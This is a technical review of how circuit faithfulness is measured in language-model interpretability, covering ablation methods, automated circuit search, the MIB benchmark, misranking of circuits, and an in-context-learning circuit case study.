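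shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j on variant j − faithfulness of circuit i on variant j

They count a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeds the variation expected from the choice of test prompts alone, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the test set. Circuits found with EAP-IG transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In entity binding on Qwen, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 27% on questions about the last box, compared with 93% for the last box's own circuit.

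The researchers regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms within one task. Three of these pairs compare names with letters in IOI, which failed on every model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 56% on letters, against 83% for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 60% on names, against 73% for the name circuit. The two circuits shared only 30% of their combined edges, compared with 58% for circuits found on separate halves of the same prompts.

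Other entries in the same table weaken this case. The GPT-2 circuit found on BABA prompts alone, which are also name prompts, scored 77% on letters, only 6 points below the letter circuit. It also beat the dedicated circuits on filler, passive and three-person prompts by 12 to 33 points. A dedicated circuit is therefore not necessarily the best one of its size, and part of a shortfall may reflect how well the search worked on each set of prompts.

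The E-Act circuit for ordinary IOI prompts scored 95% on filler prompts, which also differs from the result of Nainani and colleagues, who measured 129% for the hand-found circuit on DoubleIO. A likely reason is that Rai and colleagues keep each included edge at every token position, so the heads that detect repeated names can still respond to the second "Mary".

### One circuit can cover two tasks

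A high score on every variant would not prove that the model uses a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues combined IOI and sequence completion prompts in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small with EAP-IG:

| Prompts used in the search | Score on IOI | Score on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 63% | 24% |
| Sequence completion only | −47% | 60% |
| Half of each | 63% | 63% |

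The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, although neither of those circuits works well on the other task. It shares about 39% of its edges with only the IOI circuit, 32% with only the sequence circuit, and 27% with both. The search seems to have combined parts of two mechanisms, which can't be detected from the faithfulness percentage. Most other pairs of tasks gave similar results, but there were exceptions. With EAP on Llama, for example, a circuit for addition and entity binding scored 71% on addition but only 8% on entity binding.

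Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their algorithm records which edges matter most for each prompt, sorts prompts with similar edges into clusters, and finds one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels.

Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions, the algorithm largely separated the two variants. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven, compared with two under random grouping. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to give the algorithm the number of variants, because its own rule split the prompts into too many groups. They treat the clusters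 as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

### The worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on particular prompts within a variant. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the cases where a circuit differs most from the full model. For each of three published circuits, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and combined them into a million pairs. For every pair, they resample-ablated all edges outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. They then examined the ten pairs with the highest divergence.

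| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring completion | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst case is between 2.5 and 3.1 times the mean, which is a very large difference because the measure is logarithmic. A divergence of 5.15 means that the tokens the full model predicts are typically about 170 times less probable under the circuit. At 14.64, they are over 2 million times less probable.

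Even the average IOI result is poor for a circuit that scores 87% on logit difference. One reason is that the KL divergence covers every token, not just the two names. Another is that the researchers paired prompts freely, so a corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object as well as different names. The ablated components then supply misleading information about the whole sentence.

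The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so prompts with other objects might be just as bad. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file" that the circuit then tended to predict. Those failures reflect the replacement activations as much as the clean prompts.

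The circuit for choosing a later year did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the full model's. In these cases, the clean prompt had a late year, such as one ending in 94, and the corrupted prompt's year ended in 01. Only five two-digit endings are valid after 94, but almost all are valid after 01, so a circuit that partly reflects the corrupted prompt will spread its probability too widely.

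Finding rare failures takes many prompts. If a researcher tests 100 independent prompts, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them falls in the worst 1%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a general formula for bounding percentiles from a sample. By their formula, a researcher needs 1,049 independent prompts to be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. Such a sample can't establish the true maximum, because an untested prompt may be worse.

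The object in the sentence can also affect how well the full model does the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight possible objects. The model failed on 93% of prompts about "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. They counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, including words that are not names, so these rates are not comparable with the 0.7% in the original study. But the difference between the two rates shows that researchers cannot assume the objects in a template are interchangeable.

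### A wrong circuit or a task drawn too widely

A poor score on new prompts may mean that the circuit is wrong or incomplete. It may also mean that the circuit correctly describes what the model does on the original prompts, but the model handles the new prompts differently, even though the researcher grouped them under the same task.

The second interpretation is somewhat plausible for the duplicated names. Wang and colleagues found their circuit on sentences where only the subject recurs, so they had no reason to include heads at a second mention of the indirect object. By this argument, the 259% shows only that someone used the circuit on prompts it was not meant to cover.

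However, the three-step algorithm is not limited to those sentences. According to the algorithm, the model should have no basis for choosing when both names recur, but the full model still usually chooses correctly. The new circuits that Nainani and colleagues found also reuse all the original heads. If the model had switched to another mechanism, they should have found different heads. Their results fit better with a single mechanism whose original description was incomplete.

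Restricting the task is an even weaker defence when the circuit fails on part of the original dataset. IOI included both ABBA and BABA sentences from the start. If a circuit describes only one type well, the average over both overstated how much of the task it explained.

The switch from names to letters is more likely to involve two mechanisms, because the circuits failed in both directions on all three models. But in GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit performed well on letters, so both interpretations remain possible. It may have captured a mechanism shared by names and letters, or its 1,600 edges may include parts of two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also caution that a drop can occur because the prompts are harder for the model itself. GPT-2 small answered 68% of filler prompts and 61% of three-person prompts correctly, compared with about 99% for the two original name orders.

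If researchers can redefine the task after seeing the results, they can protect any circuit from criticism by excluding the prompts on which it fails. In the extreme case, each prompt has its own circuit, and none of these circuits predicts what the model will do on the next prompt.

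## Automated search that ranks circuits by their score

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand. Repeating that for every task and model would take too much work, so researchers have automated the search. Automated methods keep or remove edges based on the faithfulness score or an approximation of it. A flaw in the score can therefore produce the wrong circuit as well as a misleading percentage.

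### How the methods choose edges

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests the edges one by one:

1. Start with the full model.
2. Ablate one edge and run the model.
3. If the output changes by less than a threshold, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until every remaining edge has passed the test. These edges are the circuit.

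A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each removal can change the output, but not the total change. For example, 1,000 removals that each change the output by 0.0009 would all fall below a threshold of 0.001, but together they could change it by 0.9. ACDC is also slow because it runs the model once for every edge it tests.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. The researcher saves the activations from a clean and a corrupted run, then computes the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as a component's input changes. The importance of the edge from u to v is

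(clean output of u − corrupted output of u) × gradient of the metric at the input of v

The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest importance. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) explains that EAP takes the gradient only at the clean activation. This works badly when the metric does not change at a constant rate.

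Suppose an edge carries the number 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The metric equals this number up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. Ablating the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge an importance of 0.

EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), the gradient is 1 at the lowest point and 0 at the others. The average is 0.2, so the estimated importance is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More points would bring the estimate closer to the true effect of 1, but each point takes another pass through the model. One version interpolates between the corrupted and clean inputs, and another interpolates between the model's internal activations on those inputs.

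Both ACDC and EAP judge each edge separately. Methods that learn a mask adjust all edges together. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, do this in four steps:

1. Give each component or edge a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each activation h with w · h + (1 − w) · noise, where the noise has the same mean and spread as the component's usual activations.
3. Adjust all the weights by gradient descent to keep the output close to the full model's, measured by KL divergence, while penalising the information that the weights let through.
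4. Keep the components or edges with the highest weights, up to a chosen number.

This method needs no corrupted prompts. However, the weights can take intermediate values during training, while an edge in the final circuit is either present or absent, so the final circuit may behave differently from the one that the training optimised.

The choice of method affects how large a circuit seems to be. Khadka looked for the smallest circuit that reached a KL score of at least 90% on various tasks in GPT-2 small:

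| Task | Edges kept by ACDC | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Model runs needed by ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 11,918 |
| Choosing a later year | 84 | 100 | 4,383 |
| Docstring completion | 502 | 2,000 | 19,940 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 6,590 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 4,155 |

The two methods find circuits of similar size on some tasks, but on IOI one circuit has almost five times as many edges as the other. ACDC doesn't always succeed either, and its best circuit for naming a country's capital scored only 72%.

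Khadka also used reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges from the 3,000 that EAP-IG ranks highest. On each task, 30–50% of the edges the policy kept would have ranked too low for EAP-IG to include in a circuit of the same size. Deleting these edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten tasks, so EAP-IG ranks some important edges too low.

### A benchmark over many circuit sizes

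The results of comparing search methods may depend on circuit size. Mueller and colleagues therefore test each method in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges.

MIB covers IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Its models are GPT-2 small and three larger ones from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Researchers use public prompts to find circuits, then submit the circuits for scoring on hidden prompts. For IOI, the hidden prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

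At each size, the benchmark ablates everything outside the circuit by resampling and computes the normalised ratio of logit differences, F. It then summarises the results in two scores:

- **Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve of F against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **Integrated circuit–model distance (CMD):** the area between that curve and the line F = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match.

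*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives the formulas for ten sizes s₁ to s₁₀, written here with F as a fraction, not a percentage:

CPR = sum over j from 1 to 9 of (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ) × (Fⱼ + Fⱼ₊₁) / 2

CMD = sum over j from 1 to 9 of (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ) × (|1 − Fⱼ| + |1 − Fⱼ₊₁|) / 2

Suppose that the benchmark used only three sizes, and two methods produced these circuits:

| | F at 10% of edges | F at 50% | F at 100% | CPR | CMD |
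|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Method B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.31 |

For method B, CPR is 0.4 × (1.2 + 1.6)/2 + 0.5 × (1.6 + 1.0)/2 = 1.21. CMD uses the distances from 1, which are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, so it is 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.6)/2 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.31.

B's circuits score better on CPR, and A's score better on CMD. With half the model's edges, A's circuit matches the full model exactly, while B's exceeds it by 60%. B is therefore better for finding components that help performance, and A for reproducing the full model's behaviour.

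*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components with negative effects. Adding these components to a circuit lowers F, which can raise CMD. The objection is fair if CMD is meant to measure how well a method finds important components. But CMD measures how much a circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's, and a circuit with the opposing components and too few of the helpful ones does behave differently.

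Large circuits also dominate both scores, because the larger sizes are spaced further apart. The values of F at 20%, 50% and 100% of edges make up 85% of the total weight, while all sizes up to 5% make up only 7%. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 2% and match the full model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of only 0.034. In GPT-2 small, 2% of edges is about 650, three times as many as in the IOI circuit that Khadka found with ACDC. A very low CMD is therefore weak evidence about circuits small enough for a person to study.

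### Leading results

In 2025, a shared task invited teams to compete on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results on the hidden prompts for MIB's original methods and for new ones from three teams. A selection of the best scores:

| Task and model | CMD of random circuits | Lowest CMD | Highest CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 (one method from each team) | 2.43 (ensemble of four methods) |
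| IOI, Gemma | 0.69 | 0.03 (EAP-IG, activations) | 3.20 (EAP-IG, inputs) |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.75 | 0.00 (EAP-IG, both versions) | 1.04 (filtered EAP-IG edges) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.74 | 0.09 (EAP) | 1.87 (EAP-IG for whole nodes) |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.74 | 0.18 (EAP) | 0.98 (EAP-IG, inputs) |

The ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask. The filtering method starts from EAP-IG's edge scores and discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the training prompts. It also reserves a share of the circuit for edges with positive effects. Few submissions covered all the larger models, so the table does not show an overall winner.

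The random circuits have a poor CMD, about the same as the 0.749 that a method would score if its circuits recovered nothing at any size below 100%.

A method's CPR and CMD in these results may come from different circuits. On IOI in Gemma, the inputs version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If F averages 3.2 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.2, so no single series of circuits could have both scores. The benchmark probably picks the edges with the largest positive effects for CPR, and the edges with the largest effects, positive or negative, for CMD.

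Two methods from 2026, MAttr and JuntaLearner, show the same split. *Slaying the Hydra*, which introduces JuntaLearner, reports that on MIB's public test prompts, JuntaLearner does better on CMD and MAttr does better on CPR. Most of MAttr's CPR lead comes from the part of the curve above F = 1, as in the invented example, where overshoot contributes 0.31 of method B's 0.35 lead. The shared task used different test prompts, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

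An average can also hide how well a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore separates MIB's prompts by whether the model answers them correctly. On ARC Challenge, Gemma gets 237 of the 586 public test questions wrong, so mistakes are a large part of the behaviour a circuit should explain.

### Models with known circuits

InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known circuits, like the Tracr models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), InterpBench's developers start from a Tracr model and train a new one to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. Researchers can compare the edges a search finds with the edges the model is known to use.

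*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares the circuits found by three methods with the true circuits in 16 InterpBench models. On average, EAP-IG missed 1.65 true edges per model and added 0.54 false ones. Missed edges made up 72–81% of the errors for all three methods, so their circuits are more likely to be incomplete than to contain irrelevant edges.

Mueller and colleagues built a model of this kind for IOI. They measured the probability that a method ranks a true edge above an edge outside the circuit, where 0.5 is chance. The activations version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, EAP scored 0.73, and exact patching, which ablates each edge in turn, scored 0.28. Yet exact patching had the lowest CMD in their original results for IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. They suggest it may have done badly elsewhere because its long running time limited them to fewer prompts.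 The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but a low CMD on one model doesn't guarantee that the method will find the right edges in another.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng and colleagues used 14 tasks to ask whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits found by a search. Four of the tasks have published circuits in models trained on ordinary text: IOI, choosing a later year, completing docstrings, and completing acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench.

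Every comparison involved two circuits of the same size for the same task, scored in two ways:

- **Validation score:** the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts. They computed it under resample, mean and zero ablation.
- **Held-out answer agreement:** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resample ablation. For the later-year task, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a valid year.

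They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower answer agreement had the higher validation score.

In the first experiment, they made the competing circuits themselves by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a known circuit. Answer agreement usually fell as they replaced more. For IOI, it fell from 99% for the published circuit to 95% after they replaced 5% of its edges, and to 48% after 75%. Under resampling, they found misranked pairs on all 14 tasks, at rates of 0.7% to 16.3%. Zero ablation often misranked far more pairs. On the later-year task, it misranked 53.4%, compared with 4.4% under resampling.

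The second experiment used circuits from real searches. The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method called Edge-SP 30 times per task, which produced 1,680 circuits. They removed duplicates and compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The misranking rates were:

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
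| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All methods, four tasks with published circuits | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All methods, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

The rows for individual methods cover only the four tasks with published circuits. Using other metrics didn't solve the problem. Under resampling, validation scores based on the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs on these tasks, and those based on the probability difference misranked 17.6%.

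Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model gives the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. One circuit may then score higher than another because the replacement values disrupt it less, even if it reproduces less of the model's behaviour.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the ablated signals to their normal values in both circuits, trying up to 50 combinations of signals per pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the order on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, with each group made up of the ablated inputs to one component.

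### Why 99% agreement is compatible with 87% faithfulness

The published IOI circuit agrees with the full model on 99% of answers in this study, but its original faithfulness was 87%. Answer agreement depends only on which name ranks first, while the 87% measures how much of the model's logit difference between the names the circuit keeps. A circuit that kept only 10% of that difference on every prompt would still agree with the model on every answer.

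The tests also differ in their ablations and sentences, so the 99% is not a corrected version of the 87%. Geng and colleagues ablated edges by resampling and used only sentences that mention the indirect object first, while Wang and colleagues ablated heads with means and used both name orders.

### How much the reversals prove

Geng and colleagues describe answer agreement as reproducing the intact model's behaviour, but they measure it with everything outside the circuit ablated. Answer agreement is therefore subject to the same distortion as the score they use it to test.

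A validation score based on mean or zero ablation uses different replacement values from the answer-agreement measure it is checked against, which uses resampling. The 41.2% figure shows that zero ablation and resampling often rank the same circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. If the researchers had measured answer agreement under zero ablation, scores based on resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

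Under resampling, the replacement method is the same on both sides, so the 18.0% must come from differences between the metrics or between the sets of prompts. The metrics can legitimately disagree. Suppose that there are only two possible answers and that the full model and two circuits give the right one these probabilities:

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 51% | 49% | 90% |
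| Prompt 2 | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Agreement with the full model's answers | – | 50% | 100% |
| Average KL divergence from the full model | – | 0.0004 | 0.47 |

Circuit A reproduces the model's output probabilities almost perfectly but gives a different answer on one prompt where the model was nearly undecided. Circuit B gives the same answers as the model, but with very different confidence. KL divergence ranks A above B, which the study counts as an error even though A is the better circuit for most purposes. The researchers acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer, so they also report how much the two circuits differ in their agreement with the model.

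On the four tasks with published circuits, the losses from misranking searched circuits are mostly small. Under resampling, 959 pairs were misranked, with a median loss of 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more, about 0.7% of all pairs compared. Under zero ablation, 506 misranked pairs differed by that much, about 10% of all pairs compared.

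This also helps explain why EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate under resampling even though it finds good circuits. Its IOI circuits average 98% agreement and its later-year circuits almost 100%, so many pairs are nearly tied and a few answers can reverse their order. To estimate how much of the misranking is noise, one could rank the circuits by answer agreement on the validation prompts and check how often that order changes on the held-out prompts.

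InterpBench gives stronger evidence of a real problem because its circuits are known. In one of its models, zero ablation scored altered circuits above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, even though answer agreement was 61 points lower on average for those higher-scoring circuits. However, InterpBench's training method swaps activations between inputs, so its circuits are correct by the standard of resampling but not necessarily by that of zero ablation.

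The restoration experiment shows that the values outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores higher. But the 96% applies only to selected pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed by at least half a point. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some reversals might also occur by chance, although confirming them on held-out prompts makes this less likely. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control. If restoring signals reversed those just as often, that would be evidence of unstable rankings rather than of normal signals correcting them. As Geng and colleagues note, the restored signals can also carry information the circuit would not have computed itself.

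Together, the results support using resample ablation to tell good circuits from poor ones, but not to choose between circuits whose scores are close. They also give little reason to trust a ranking based only on zero ablation.

### Checks beyond a single score

Some recent tools report several checks instead of one percentage. Seth and colleagues developed CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 search algorithms and six diagnostics that a researcher can run together. They chose this design because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

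CircuitKIT also makes it easier to check whether different kinds of search find the same circuit. Agreement between EAP and EAP-IG is weak evidence, because both estimate the same effect from gradients. Agreement between EAP and contextual decomposition would be stronger evidence, because contextual decomposition uses neither gradients nor corrupted prompts. It splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both forward through the model.

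Researchers can also use the library to prune, edit or fine-tune a model based on a circuit, then test the modified model on standard benchmarks. The results provide evidence from outside the original task. If a circuit is specific to one behaviour, an edit restricted to it should change that behaviour and leave others mostly intact.

Khadka applied three checks to the circuits that his trained policy found for tasks it had not seen during training:

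- **Known components:** does the circuit contain the components that researchers had previously identified by hand?
- **Necessity:** does ablating the circuit remove the behaviour?
- **Specificity:** does a random circuit of the same size fail?

The circuits contained all 7 known components for gendered pronouns, 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement, and 7 of 8 for acronyms. After Khadka ablated the circuits, the model's KL score fell to between −5% and 4%, about the same as for the empty circuit. The random circuits scored about 0%.

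These checks rule out some failures that a faithfulness percentage would miss, but they are fairly easy to pass. The check for known components doesn't penalize a circuit for including irrelevant ones, so the full model would get a perfect score. The circuits here had between 480 and 1,175 edges, which left plenty of room for the few components on each list. A large circuit can also pass the necessity check because it includes parts that many tasks depend on. A more informative check would be to ablate the circuit and test whether the model can still do other tasks.

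## An in-context-learning circuit compared with random and rival circuits

A faithfulness percentage is easier to interpret next to the scores of other circuits. A circuit that recovers 60% of a model's performance is unimpressive if random sets of heads recover 50%, but not if they recover nothing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports the figures needed for this comparison.

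### The task and the proposed circuit

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Gao and Gao study a simple form of it, in which each line of the prompt consists of a sentence, an arrow and a label. Complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The last line stops after the arrow, and the model has to supply the label. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model can only learn their meaning from the prompt.

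The main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in total. The score is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For single-token labels, the margin equals the logit difference.

According to Gao and Gao, the model uses its examples as a lookup table:

| Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
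|---|---|---|
| Writers (about 20) | Label tokens | Copy the class of the preceding sentence to its label |
| Duplicate-token heads (16) | Label tokens | Detect that a label has occurred before |
| Pooling heads | Final arrow | Collect this signal, which switches on the readers |
| Query heads (2) | Final arrow | Supply the class of the new sentence |
| Readers (about 90) | Final arrow | Find examples of the same class and copy their labels |
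| Copiers | Final arrow | Turn what the readers collected into logits |
| Brakes (24) | Final arrow | Lower the logit of the most recent label |

To check the heads' roles, the researchers ablated groups of them on new prompts and compared the effects with those of ablating random groups from the same layers. Ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads changed it by 0.02. Ablating the brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. The brakes therefore resemble the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

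### What 79 heads recover

To test faithfulness, the researchers kept 79 heads and replaced the outputs of the other 1,073 with outputs from another prompt that used the same two labels. Of the 79 heads, 67 came from the classes above, and the researchers added the other 12 after ablating heads one at a time.

They did this only at the final arrow. All 1,152 heads ran normally at every earlier position, including the label tokens, where the writers and duplicate-token heads act. The test therefore measures how well the 79 heads read the lookup table, not whether the named writers could build it without the rest of the model.

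The researchers used two kinds of label: symbols such as "foo" and "bar", and rare words such as "quil" and "zorp". They report the other runs as changes from the full model's margin. With no heads at the final arrow, for example, the margin on symbol labels changes by −0.69, from 0.55 to −0.14. The table converts all the changes into margins and adds both ratios, with the run without heads as the zero point of the normalised one:

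| Heads kept at the arrow | Symbols: margin | Plain | Normalised | Rare words: margin | Plain | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 100% | 100% | 1.14 | 100% | 100% |
| The 79 heads | 0.27 | 49% | 59% | 0.67 | 59% | 51% |
| Random set of similar size | −0.10 | −18% | 6% | 0.16 | 14% | −3% |
| None | −0.14 | −25% | 0% | 0.19 | 17% | 0% |

Gao and Gao summarise the result as about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. That matches the plain ratio for rare words, but the plain ratio for symbols is 49%. When the replacements were averages over prompts with the same labels, the plain ratios were 60% for symbols and 77% for rare words.

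The two formulas also rank the labels differently. The plain ratio is higher for rare words than for symbols because the model without heads already has a small positive margin on rare words and a slightly negative one on symbols. The data are too noisy to show which labels the circuit handles better. For symbols, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the margin runs from 0.09 to 0.50 nats, which corresponds to a plain ratio between 9% and 84% if the full model's margin is treated as exact.

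The comparison with the random set is more secure, because even a drop of 0.50 is smaller than the random set's 0.65. The random set also does about as well as no heads, so keeping about 80 heads does not in itself preserve performance.

### How the comparison exposed a bad test

The researchers had first tried a different replacement, averages over ordinary text, and with it the named heads kept none of the margin. The random set and the run without heads gave results within 0.1 nats of the circuit's, so the test could not distinguish any set of heads from any other. Without these comparisons, the result would have looked like a failure of the circuit. Gao and Gao explain that the ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the task's own prompts. Replacing a thousand heads this way gave the late layers an input unlike anything they normally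 receive.

A second mistake raised the score. The dataset stored each prompt twice in a row, once with each pair of labels, and the code took its replacement activations from the next prompt. For symbol labels, the next prompt often had the same sentences and the same correct class, so the replacements could supply the information the circuit was supposed to provide. The 79 heads appeared to exceed the full model's margin by 0.49 nats, a plain ratio of almost 190%. With a properly matched prompt, the ratio fell to 49%.

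### When 189 heads beat the full model

Gao and Gao later tested labels that are ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food". They ablated heads one at a time and found another 110 that mattered on these prompts. They added these heads to the circuit, for a total of 189, and repeated the test with symbols and rare words.

The margin was now 1.44 for symbols and 2.40 for rare words, which gives plain ratios of 262% and 211%. The normalised ratios, which use the same run without heads as their zero point, are 229% and 233%. A random set of the same size again scored close to zero, with margins of −0.09 and 0.16.

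The circuit can do better than the model because many of the omitted heads work against the correct label. The circuit includes the named brakes, but the unnamed heads in the later layers also lower the margin on balance. Removing those in layers 20–27 raised the margin by 0.40 nats for symbols and 0.99 for rare words, and removing those in layers 28–35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. The selection method probably contributed, because the researchers chose 73 of the circuit's 110 heads for lowering the margin when individually ablated, which tends to favor helpful heads and leave out opposing ones.

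Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. If removing a group of heads raises the margin, the opposing heads in that group outweigh the helpful ones, but some helpful heads may still be missing from the circuit. If completeness means matching the full model, 262% is a worse result than 49% because it is further from 100%.

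The results also show why reaching 100% is not a good reason to stop adding heads. The smaller set scores well below 100% and the larger one well above it, so adding the 110 heads in small groups would presumably produce a circuit at about 100%. The size of that circuit would depend on the order in which the researchers added helpful and opposing heads. The naive IOI circuit came close to 100% in a similar way, because the effects of the helpful and opposing heads it omitted roughly cancelled out.

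The score of the 189 heads also depends on the labels, closely matching the model's score on one kind of label and far exceeding it on another. For ordinary words, Gao and Gao averaged the margin over prompts with the labels the right way round and prompts with them swapped, which cancels the effect of the words' meanings. On this measure, the circuit's plain ratio was 94% with resampling and 134% with averages.

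### How sparse is this circuit?

The 79 heads are 7% of the model's heads, and the 189 are 16%. But few of them are important individually. Ablating any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, and ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao say that the heads added for word labels barely matter on symbol prompts, yet adding all 110 raised the margin by 1.17 nats.

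They argue that the model needs many heads because each has a limited effect on the output. No head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads (1.3/0.2 = 6.5). When they changed the class of the final sentence, it took 14 heads to account for half of the resulting change and 46 for 80%.

Limited output per head does not seem to be the only reason the circuit uses many heads. Removing 17 of the 20 main readers lowered the rare-word margin by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the outputs of the other three recovered only about half of that loss. This suggests that the 17 readers carry information the other three lack, and that a smaller circuit made from the strongest heads would miss it.

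### Testing circuits against many random ones

One random set cannot show how often a random circuit would do as well as the proposed one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests to answer this and related questions in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test compares the observed result with a reference distribution, which describes the results expected if the null hypothesis were true. The researchers reject the null hypothesis if a result at least as extreme has a probability below 5% under that distribution.

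| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on roughly half of the prompts (40–60%) | Counts expected by chance at those rates |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores on the same prompts | The same scores, shuffled among prompts |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a useless edge does, more than 90% of the time | 1,000 to 10,000 edges from random paths added to the circuit |
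| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | 100 random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | 100 random circuits, drawn either from outside the proposed one or from the whole model |

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the researchers cannot reject it. For minimality, they test every edge and adjust for the number of tests. In the last two tests, the null hypothesis describes an unremarkable circuit, so a circuit passes if they reject it.

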